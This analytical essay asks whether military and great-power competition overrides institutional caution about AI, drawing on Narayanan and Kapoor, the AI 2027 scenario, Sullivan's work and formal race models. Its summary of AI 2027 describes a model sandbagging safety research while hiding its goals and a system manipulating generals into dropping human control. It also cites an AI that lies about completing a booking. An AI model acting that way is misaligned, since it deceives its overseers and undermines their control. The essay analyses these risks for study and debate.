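# Whether Military and Great-Power Competition Overrides Institutional Caution about AI

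## The institutional brakes on AI, and why armed forces are a disputed exception

Institutions adopt artificial intelligence (AI) at very different speeds. Suppose a developer offers the same general-purpose model to a hospital and an army. The hospital wants to use it to flag patients who are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Before doctors can rely on the model, the hospital has to satisfy a medical regulator, run its own validation tests and convince the doctors, who can be sued for their mistakes. This may take years. The army wants to use the model to sort through surveillance reports. It might have the model running within weeks, because it has no medical regulator to satisfy, faces few lawsuits and has an adversary that may be trying out something similar.

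The institutional brakes on a technology are the regulation, liability, testing, procurement rules, professional norms and company policies that slow or limit its use. Some observers argue that military and great-power competition overrides them, because armed forces under threat will adopt and pay for AI even if lawyers and testers object. Others reply that defence ministries buy slowly and that commanders distrust tools that fail. AI companies are at least willing to supply the military. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, reports in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026) that the Pentagon signed contracts in mid-2025 worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, all of which also sell their models to civilians.

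### The normal-technology thesis

The best-known argument that institutional caution will continue to slow AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and organisations stayed in charge. They use "normal" to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

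*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to society into stages. Invention is the development of new methods that extend what AI can do, such as large language models (the systems behind chatbots). Innovation turns a method into a product. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, which share the paper's title, give the example of an AI code editor. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the product. Diffusion is the broader social process through which use grows. If a technology is disruptive enough, diffusion may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law.

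Different factors slow each stage. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had barely shown up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their plants around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Self-driving cars show what can slow product development. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours, but the cars needed more than two decades because safety concerns limited how many could go out, and how far, in each round.

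Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where errors do the most harm, and their main example is a hospital tool. Epic, a maker of medical software, built a system to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. It had learned partly from whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which isn't known when a prediction would be useful. Such a flaw is hard to spot in a model with many inputs. But hospitals were already using the tool widely when outside researchers published its failures in 2021, so the example is better evidence that caution is warranted than that hospitals are cautious.

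Narayanan and Kapoor's broader evidence is stronger. They and their colleagues had listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, including criminal risk scores and the screening of families for child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and none used modern methods. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce many of the limits on AI use, and the European Union's AI Act adds strict requirements for high-risk systems. They therefore predict that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks".

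Most of these limits lie outside the technology, so the two authors think their argument holds even if AI methods advance arbitrarily fast. Narayanan qualified this in a July 2026 keynote lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying the framework is right "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that human and organisational change sets the pace more than capability does, but they add that institutions need serious reform to keep providing stability.

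The short-timeline forecasters expect such a discontinuity soon. They are best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others in April 2025, in which rivalry between the United States and China plays a large part. They think AI will transform the world within about a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now forecast that a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The biggest reason for their update was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

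### Deployment and diffusion

The two camps disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this disagreement to people confusing deployment, which makes a capability available to users, with diffusion, its spread into regular, consequential use. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it much. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. One study found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

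In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors reported using AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation deter doctors from going much further.

Newer figures challenge this picture somewhat. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88% of organisations use AI. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that household electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of American homes and the telephone about six, but that diffusion times have been falling since. "Decades" would already look wrong if diffusion meant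 only that people had tried AI, but the thesis concerns how much of an institution's consequential work comes to depend on AI, which user counts barely measure.

The evidence about armies has the same problem. Sullivan points out that the Pentagon has already deployed the most capable AI models to millions of personnel. Deployment gives personnel access to the models, but it does not show diffusion, which would mean, for example, that an intelligence unit can no longer do its daily work without the software. Contracts and press releases cannot establish that this has happened.

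### What the essay leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor did not test their normal-technology thesis on armed forces, the setting where rivalry is strongest. Their cases come from hospitals, factories, cars and courts. In discussing arms races, they write, "We explicitly exclude military AI from our analysis", because it involves "classified capabilities and unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". They repeat the exclusion later, when they argue that accidents with civilian AI resemble those of nuclear power and that nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison.

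Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside because it is secret and peculiar. Sullivan takes this as recognition that military AI is an exception to gradual diffusion, but they did not write that. Their reasons for omitting the subject do not imply that armies adopt AI quickly, and its peculiarities might just as well slow adoption.

He could make his argument without the concession. As he describes them, the civilian brakes work because somebody can hold an institution accountable for a bad decision. A doctor who follows an AI output outside standard practice faces liability for any resulting harm. A firm that rushes out a faulty hiring tool gets sued, and judges notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation. When armed forces fail, taxpayers and civilians on the battlefield bear much of the harm, and classification hides many of the errors. Waiting also looks dangerous when a competitor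 may move first.

Armed forces may well be free of the brakes that hold back a hospital, yet be subject to others that a hospital never meets, such as weapons procurement and military security approvals. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, has called its acquisition of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow". Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software contractor Palantir, blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for a loss of deterrence against China. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports both complaints, though it warns of the dangers of moving fast. Neither man is a neutral witness, and Palantir stands to profit from quicker buying, but their campaign against these brakes suggests that the brakes still have some effect. Money is probably not the constraint, since the Pentagon's budget rose by more than 13% to $1 trillion for fiscal year 2026, though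 that figure doesn't show how quickly the money turns into AI that soldiers use.

### Three claims in the word "bypass"

To say that competition lets AI "bypass" institutional caution is to run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim is that armed forces adopt AI faster than civilians do. This is a claim about diffusion, and researchers can test it by comparing how soon and how heavily soldiers and, for example, doctors come to rely on comparable tools. If it is right, the normal-technology thesis has an exception, possibly a big one, but its account of civilian life could still hold.

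A different claim is that rivalry funds capability growth, meaning improvement in what the best AI models can do, whether or not anyone uses them. Assessing it requires knowing whether the research is driven by the money and fears of defence ministries, of governments anxious about a rival, or of companies seeking customers. A state could buy enormous numbers of cheap AI-guided drones without advancing the best models, or subsidise those models while its own officers did not use them. The claim matters most to the short-timeline forecasters, because their dates depend on the pace of AI research.

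Another claim is that rivalry weakens civilian rules. A government that fears falling behind another country might exempt AI developers, or the hospitals and banks that use their products, from regulation, even without military involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this possibility and, in April 2025, saw no sign of a rush to careless adoption. Weaker civilian rules would threaten their thesis more directly than fast military adoption would, because they count on civilian regulators to keep doing their job.

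### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the forecasters. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of a workshop that July, where several of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

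They agreed that even by 2029, AI might still be unusable in high-assurance settings, where users need near-certainty that a system will not fail. A system that does well on average can still make rare errors, and in the worst case it can behave far worse than any person would. They gave the example of an AI that is asked to book a flight to Paris, gets lost on the website, books nothing, and then lies that it has done the job. They thought AI would be reliable enough to be useful where a person can reasonably check its work.

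This was agreement on a possibility, and parts of it have held up better than others. At the time, the three forecasters gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for "strong AGI", which the group defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. All the signatories thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now give 2027 dates, which are hard to reconcile with that view, so the common ground on reliability has probably shrunk.

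The signatories were firmer about control, and all agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems. Their extreme cases include data centres, government decision-making and nuclear weapons. The forecasters added in a note that it might make sense to give AI systems important responsibilities one day, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are adequately controlled or reliably act as people intend.

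That statement is advice, and no armed force has signed it. It also does not cover software that proposes a target and waits for an officer's approval, because such software does not have autonomous control of anything. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that this kind of approval was a good safeguard. They wrote in the April essay that when a person must review every decision, in most cases either the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe system wins out. They were writing about civilian uses, and the pressure to drop the reviewer would presumably be greater between armies at war.

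## The case that rivalry overrides caution

The argument that rivalry overrides caution has two main versions. *AI 2027* argues that a few aggressive adopters set the pace, and that fear of China will keep them from slowing down. Sullivan, the West Point law professor, thinks that armed forces are a different kind of institution, where the pressures that make a hospital careful are weak or even discourage caution. A reader can accept either version and reject the other.

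### The most aggressive adopters

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, accept that some institutions will resist AI for as long as they can, much as some government archives still haven't moved to computers. But they argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine the speed.

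The forecasters base their argument partly on how people get access to AI. To install a sepsis predictor in the 2010s, a hospital's medical director had to sit through long meetings, pay a vendor millions of dollars, connect the software to the hospital's systems and send the doctors to training sessions. Somebody cautious could object at every step. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan just types it in. The forecasters cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one of them, himself a doctor, thinks the number is about right. The American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor use gives a much lower figure for second opinions. The two surveys probably measured different things, and neither shows how often doctors acted on the answer.

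The forecasters also doubt that visible failures put people off. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. The Pentagon awarded xAI a contract the same month. But people who ask a chatbot to settle an argument lose little if it is wrong, so their tolerance is weak evidence of what a surgeon or a battalion commander would accept.

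The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, the government and the military the most important adopters of AI. The companies have few regulators to satisfy, know the models better than anyone and already use them in their own research. When the forecasters discuss government, they mainly mean politicians and their staff. They cite a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and suggest that AI could come to influence the regulations that restrain it. They say much less about the military. They say they don't know the details, but infer from the Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies that it plans to use AI in some way.

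The argument that rivalry overrides caution is much better developed for AI companies than for armies. If a company uses its models to build better ones, other people can soon use those better models, whether or not they were in a hurry. An army that gives chatbots to its staff officers does not improve the chatbots much. Its eagerness affects other institutions only if they feel they have to copy it, and the forecasters use their scenario to explain why they would.

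### How fear of China works in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a story with dates whose events are predictions or inventions. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the big questions, including how far the government would get involved. The team then added details it knew were individually improbable, because a vague story would be harder to check or argue with.

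The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models are named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. In late 2026 the Pentagon gives OpenBrain contracts for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and the procurement process slow integration. At this point institutions are still delaying adoption, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

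In the scenario *AI 2027*, institutional safeguards begin to fail in February 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, shows its model Agent-2 to the government, partly because the executive branch is the only body that could stop the company and would resent finding out later. Defence officials are most interested in hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Chinese spies then steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The President orders cyberattacks in return, both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team.

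The theft greatly reduces the United States' lead, and the measures to prevent further theft also remove some of the people most likely to urge caution. OpenBrain's Pentagon contract now requires security clearances. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or influence because their superiors fear they might become whistleblowers.

In the fictional scenario AI 2027, AI systems are doing most of OpenBrain's research by August. Defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could blind an opponent or undermine nuclear deterrence. The President asks whether it is safe to connect the models to military command-and-control networks, and OpenBrain assures him that they are obedient and well tested. China is losing the race and wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

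The main test of caution comes in the autumn, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. Adding random noise to the model makes it better at some safety research tasks, as if the noise had disrupted a deliberate effort to do them badly. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it understands what is going on. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the story to the *New York Times*, the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain then makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem.

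In November DeepCent is three months behind, and the Chinese leader offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them. A month earlier, the United States could not stop because China was too close. If officials treat both a small lead and a growing one as reasons to continue, no lead will ever seem the right size for slowing down.

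In the AI 2027 scenario, the armed forces don't hand real control to AI until 2028. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons, and promises a way to resist them. Senior officers put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Chinese AIs make the same case to their own side.

Fear of China is only part of the explanation in this story. In its summary, the AI Futures Project points out that the company leaders and senior defence officials who make the decision would lose a lot of power if they slowed the research down. By 2028, a superintelligent system is also deliberately frightening the generals. The story therefore gives readers who doubt that such a system will exist soon no reason to think that commanders will drop human control. The October vote is easier to apply to the real world because it requires only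 a close rival, ambiguous evidence of danger and decision-makers with something to lose, all of which are common.

Even that vote is close enough that two members could have reversed it. The forecasters also wrote a second ending in which the company does slow down, though they considered the "race" ending more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried for some time to write an ending with a longer, safer slowdown, but had trouble finding geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. Still, they do not regard the race as unstoppable. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and thinks plausible enough to aim for, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

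### The scenario's dates and the real contracts

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with the four AI companies on 14 July 2025 (CDAO, 2025), more than a year before the equivalent contracts in *AI 2027*. The forecasters pointed this out in their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, and it suggests that they had underestimated the Pentagon's willingness to sign.

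The comparison is less exact than it looks, because the text has changed. In the original version from April 2025, the AI Futures Project had the Pentagon "quietly" begin contracting OpenBrain in late 2026. In the version now on the website, the Pentagon "quietly but significantly begins scaling up" its contracting, which assumes that some contracts already exist. The original also included a note about the type of contract, a flexible agreement that avoids many of the usual procurement rules. The forecasters said they had picked it to be concrete and were not at all confident in it.

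The more important half of the prediction was that integration would be slow, and the date of a contract cannot test that. CDAO said the companies would help develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a series of steps by itself, so the awards paid for work that still had to be done. The office also said the awards proved that defence acquisition could keep up with new technology, but its job is to speed up adoption, so it would be expected to say that.

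The forecasters' general record is respectable, but it doesn't help much here because it doesn't cover the military part of the scenario, which begins only in late 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. AI has since sped up, and in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI's own contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. One error favours the forecasters' argument. They had imagined OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but by early 2026 they thought the real gap between the top companies was no more than two months. If a close competitor makes pausing harder, then pausing is harder than they supposed.

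*AI 2027* mainly supports one of the three claims combined in "bypass", that rivalry speeds capability growth. Rivalry does this in an unusual way in the story, because each proposal to stop fails because of it. OpenBrain does not depend on Pentagon money, since it earns $35 billion in 2026 and its military contracts become significant only late that year. In the story's China, the state pushes capability growth more directly, by nationalising AI research and sending most new chips to one enormous site.

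The scenario gives little support to the claim that armed forces adopt AI faster than civilians. In 2026, software companies are already changing whom they hire, while paperwork is slowing the Pentagon down. Both governments loosen civilian rules only in 2028, when they waive red tape in special economic zones to speed up military production.

### Why Sullivan thinks armed forces are different

Sullivan's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, because it concerns today's armies and contractors. He describes three mechanisms, each of which disables a different civilian check.

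He first argues that military incentives weaken the professional habit of waiting for proof. A profitable company has little reason to abandon a process that works, and a doctor who sticks to established treatments is unlikely to get into trouble for it. But an officer faces an opponent, and even a small advantage in speed or precision may decide a fight. Commanders often say that "the enemy gets a vote", meaning that a plan succeeds only if it survives what the other side does. Nobody knows how useful military AI will be. A hospital responds to that kind of uncertainty by asking for another trial, while military planners prepare for the possibility that AI will be very useful and that the enemy will have it first.

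Armed forces also have the means to act on this fear. They can buy in secret, use fast-track procurement or invoke "urgent needs" to field experimental systems. They can order adoption from the top, as the Pentagon did in its January 2026 AI strategy, whereas private firms each decide for themselves when to adopt a technology.

This mechanism depends on what officials believe about a rival, which may be wrong. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that countries were clearly competing to adopt military AI but that "arms race" was the wrong description (CNAS, 2021). The belief can still change behaviour. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, urges the West not to slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries accelerate their offensive ones. An adversary that sees the West following this advice has a reason to accelerate, even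 if it had no such plan before. In the AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argues that talk of an arms race with China also helps the industry avoid safety scrutiny of military products and win favour by promising unproven technology. If she is right, the industry's marketing is weakening caution at least as much as any Chinese threat is.

In Sullivan's next mechanism, liability and market discipline stop working because the buyer doesn't pay for its own mistakes. A company that buys bad software usually bears the loss, but a defence ministry can finance several competing AI suppliers at once and expect some of them to disappoint, because taxpayers cover the cost.

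Soldiers and civilians may die if a weapon being tested in combat fails. Sullivan cites "Test in Ukraine", a programme in which Brave1, a government-backed organisation, invites foreign arms companies to try their products at the front. Brave1's head advertises that companies needn't wait months for testing permits and that military experts respond almost at once. If a product fails, Ukrainians suffer, while the foreign manufacturer still gets useful data. The example is better evidence about the manufacturers than about Ukraine, whose government has strong reasons to care whether a weapon works.

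Targeting software could increase harm to civilians even if it made no mistakes, whereas civilian tools usually do less harm as they become more accurate. Under the law of armed conflict, a commander must weigh the civilian harm expected from each strike against that strike's expected military advantage, but no rule requires adding up the harm from all the strikes. If software finds many more lawful targets, as Israel's systems reportedly did in Gaza, an army can make many more strikes that each pass the test, and the number of civilians it may lawfully kill rises with them.

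Secrecy removes a third safeguard, outside review. Independent researchers showed how badly Epic's sepsis tool performed by studying it in hospitals and publishing their results. They could not do this with a classified targeting system. If someone sues, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

After a strike, an army often does not know who was in the building and may have no way to find out, and its officers are under pressure to record a success. Sullivan cites military researchers who found that about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 resulted from misidentification, with confirmation bias a recurring problem. These incidents show that armies had trouble recognising errors even when people made all the judgements. They predate today's AI, so they are not evidence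 that it makes the problem worse, but an officer who expects to see a fighter may not look very hard for reasons to doubt software that reports one.

Sullivan's article supports one of the three claims, that armed forces adopt AI faster than civilians do. He says in passing that several governments are racing to advance the technology, but he doesn't show that they have sped up capability growth. Nor does he argue that rivalry weakens civilian rules. His contrast between military and civilian use depends on those rules still working, since otherwise the military would not look abnormal. He doesn't think the situation is hopeless. He recommends legal review while engineers are still designing a system, and he notes that governments eventually created new law to control the spread of nuclear weapons.

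### When the most aggressive adopter's AI fails

The forecasters' rule that the most aggressive adopters set the pace works well for AI companies because they can tell fairly quickly whether their tools are any good. They can check whether code runs and whether a new model beats the old one. If a company gave its research to an AI that was bad at research, it would fall behind and more careful competitors would set the pace. The evidence that AI now speeds up work at Anthropic therefore supports the rule, whereas enthusiasm alone would not. The exception is the failure that *AI 2027* describes, in which a model does excellent research while hiding its goals.

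An army influences others mainly through imitation. A general who hears that a rival has given its brigades an AI planning tool may order one for his own. If the tool is useless, the rival will probably classify that fact, and may keep boasting about the tool to deter its enemies. Other armies could then copy a failure for years. An army whose AI doesn't work could therefore determine how fast others spend on AI, and even how fast they deploy it. It would be much less likely to determine how fast AI diffuses, since a staff officer who finds that the tool produces bad plans can leave it switched on and plan by hand. Formal models of races often leave out this problem by assuming that whoever moves faster gains an advantage.

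War makes bad software harder to ignore because the enemy can exploit its failures. An army loses ground and people when its drones miss or its plans send a column into an ambush. An army fighting an equal opponent should therefore adopt useful tools quickly and also drop useless ones quickly. Sullivan's article largely overlooks this kind of accountability, which is much weaker in peacetime or against an opponent too weak to exploit a mistake.

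Combat can also correct errors that lose battles far better than errors that kill civilians. If software mistakes a tank for a lorry, the tank may shoot back, but an army that kills a civilian because its software took him for a fighter may not notice any loss to itself. Even a quick and well-informed military adopter might therefore leave errors that kill civilians uncorrected.

### Weak accountability and poor adoption

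Sullivan infers fast adoption from weak accountability, but one of his own examples suggests otherwise. He notes that many expensive weapons projects disappointed or never reached the battlefield. Taxpayers bore the cost, as his argument requires, but armies did not adopt the weapons that never reached the battlefield. The ability to pass on costs explains why a defence ministry can afford to start many AI projects, but not whether soldiers will ever rely on the results.

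Weak accountability can also remove a reason to adopt AI. A company that ignores a useful tool may lose customers to one that uses it, but an army cannot go bankrupt, and between wars an officer who takes no interest in AI may face no consequences. This may be why the Pentagon's leaders thought it necessary, as Sullivan reports, to threaten the resources of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. They would have had little need to do so if fear of China had already made officers eager. The threat might work, but a unit could also respond with token use, such as running a chatbot during an exercise and mentioning it in the report.

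The Brennan Center argues that regulation and oversight, from acquisition to deployment, can determine whether a military AI programme succeeds. The civilian cases make that seem plausible. People who receive as many false alerts as Epic's tool produced tend to stop reading them. Better testing would have delayed the tool's arrival in hospitals, but doctors might have had more reason to use it once it came. An army that skips testing could likewise get its software to the troops sooner without realising that they trust it less as a result. That would count as slow diffusion, which is what the normal-technology thesis is about.

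Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI at CNAS, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", which depends on whose organisational culture can use the technology successfully. On this view, the most dangerous rival is the one that uses AI most competently, which may not be the most aggressive one. A general who believed this would respond to Chinese progress by demanding better tests and training, so rivalry would strengthen one source of caution. But he would first have to know how well the Chinese systems worked, which is usually secret and harder to observe than budgets and parades.

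## What race models say about competition and safety

A state that arms itself for protection can frighten a neighbour into arming too, and both may end up less safe than when they started, even if neither wants a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, thinks "security dilemma" describes military competition in AI better than "arms race" does. He takes his definition from the political scientist Robert Jervis and a qualification from another, Charles Glaser, who pointed out that making a rival less safe is not always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. The problem is how the rival reacts. Before the gas attacks of the First World War, German interest in chemical weapons grew partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. The attacks added to the suffering of soldiers on both sides, and neither army gained much.

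Scharre's biggest worry about AI is speed. If one side automates its defences to react faster, the other may feel it has to do the same, even if it trusts its own software no more than before. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

### A race between two teams

The security dilemma explains why rivals react to each other, but not how much safety they will give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates this for a simple race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with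 probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds losing to that rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the follower. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s. The follower therefore stays behind if

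s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e = 1, the follower would drop every precaution for any chance of winning. The leader then has to cut its own safety to 0.2 to stay in front, and the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and e = 0.4, the leader can stay in front with a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. If e is 0.2 or lower, the follower would rather let a careful leader win than take the risks needed to beat it, so the leader takes every precaution and the risk is zero.

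The same lead can be perfectly safe or very dangerous, depending on how much each side minds losing to the other. Enmity does not have to be extreme to matter, since with a lead of 0.2 the risk reaches 10% when e is only about 0.22. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

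A larger lead lets the leader in this model be more careful, unless it was already taking every precaution. The officials in *AI 2027*, by contrast, keep racing when their lead grows. Underestimating the lead can also raise the risk. If both sides believed that a lead of 0.2 was only 0.1, then at e = 0.4 the leader would choose a safety level of 0.25, and the risk would rise from 50% to 75%.

### More teams and more information

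Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Precautions can never lower a team's score by more than 1 point, so skill matters more than cutting corners when µ is high, and the risk falls as µ rises. The table applies their formulas to µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
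|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are known, this is because the best team's lead over the second best tends to shrink as more teams join. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field.

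The three researchers were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Without that information, a team gains little by slightly reducing its precautions, because a small cut would rarely decide the race, but two teams that know they are nearly level can both see that a small cut would decide it. Once teams know their own capabilities, the effect of also learning their rivals' is less clear. That knowledge never reduces the risk at maximum enmity, but it can make the race safer when enmity and µ are both low.

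This looks like an argument for secrecy and against the usual view that rivals should be open with each other. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps takes a position close to the usual view. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do and miscalculate, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself the danger, because fierce competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security.

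Kreps worries that a state will misjudge its rival and start a conflict, while the model by Armstrong and colleagues includes only accidents with the AI itself. Secrecy could reduce the risk of such accidents but increase the risk of conflict. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement to slow down would need.

### When holding back is the better choice

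In the earlier race models, each team makes one choice and cannot bargain. Later work examines whether rivals would still race under less rigid conditions, and the answers depend heavily on what each side expects to gain by winning.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favour racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a view the paper disputes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best if it races while the other holds back, and racing is the better choice whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side does best if both hold back and races only because it fears that the other will.

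Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. These beliefs might persuade the United States to race. But if the advantage would be decisive, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to fight before the leader gains it. The winner might also lose control of the superintelligence, or find that such concentrated power undermined democracy at home. A government that took these risks seriously would prefer a joint halt to winning the race.

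Two governments that both want to stop may keep going if neither can check on the other. This situation is more promising than a prisoner's dilemma because inspectors can reduce mistrust but cannot do much about a government that would rather win.

Race models also differ on whether a bigger danger would itself slow the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it would, because they measure enmity (e) relative to the gap between a team's own success and a disaster. If the disaster gets worse and nothing else changes, e falls and the leader can be more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model the catastrophe hurts both players alike, so it cancels out when each compares moving first with waiting, and both race however large the catastrophe is.

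In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, two firms choose how fast to advance while the threshold for safe development rises over time. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, a result closer to Kreps's view of secrecy than to Armstrong's.

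The disagreement is probably about whether one side's restraint reduces the total danger. A government gains little by waiting if a rival will build the same unsafe system next month anyway, but it may gain a great deal if the rival would slow down too. The models cannot show which of these is true of the United States and China.

### Scharre's test for an arms race

All these models assume that a race is under way. Scharre denies that military AI is an arms race, using a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under that test, two or more countries of roughly comparable strength must be increasing military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, whereas growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 20% or 25%.

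Scharre thinks the United States and China may well meet the conditions about strength and rivalry, but he thinks AI doesn't meet the condition about spending. Bloomberg Government found $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7% of the total. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre put the share at about 1% and said, "That's not even a priority."

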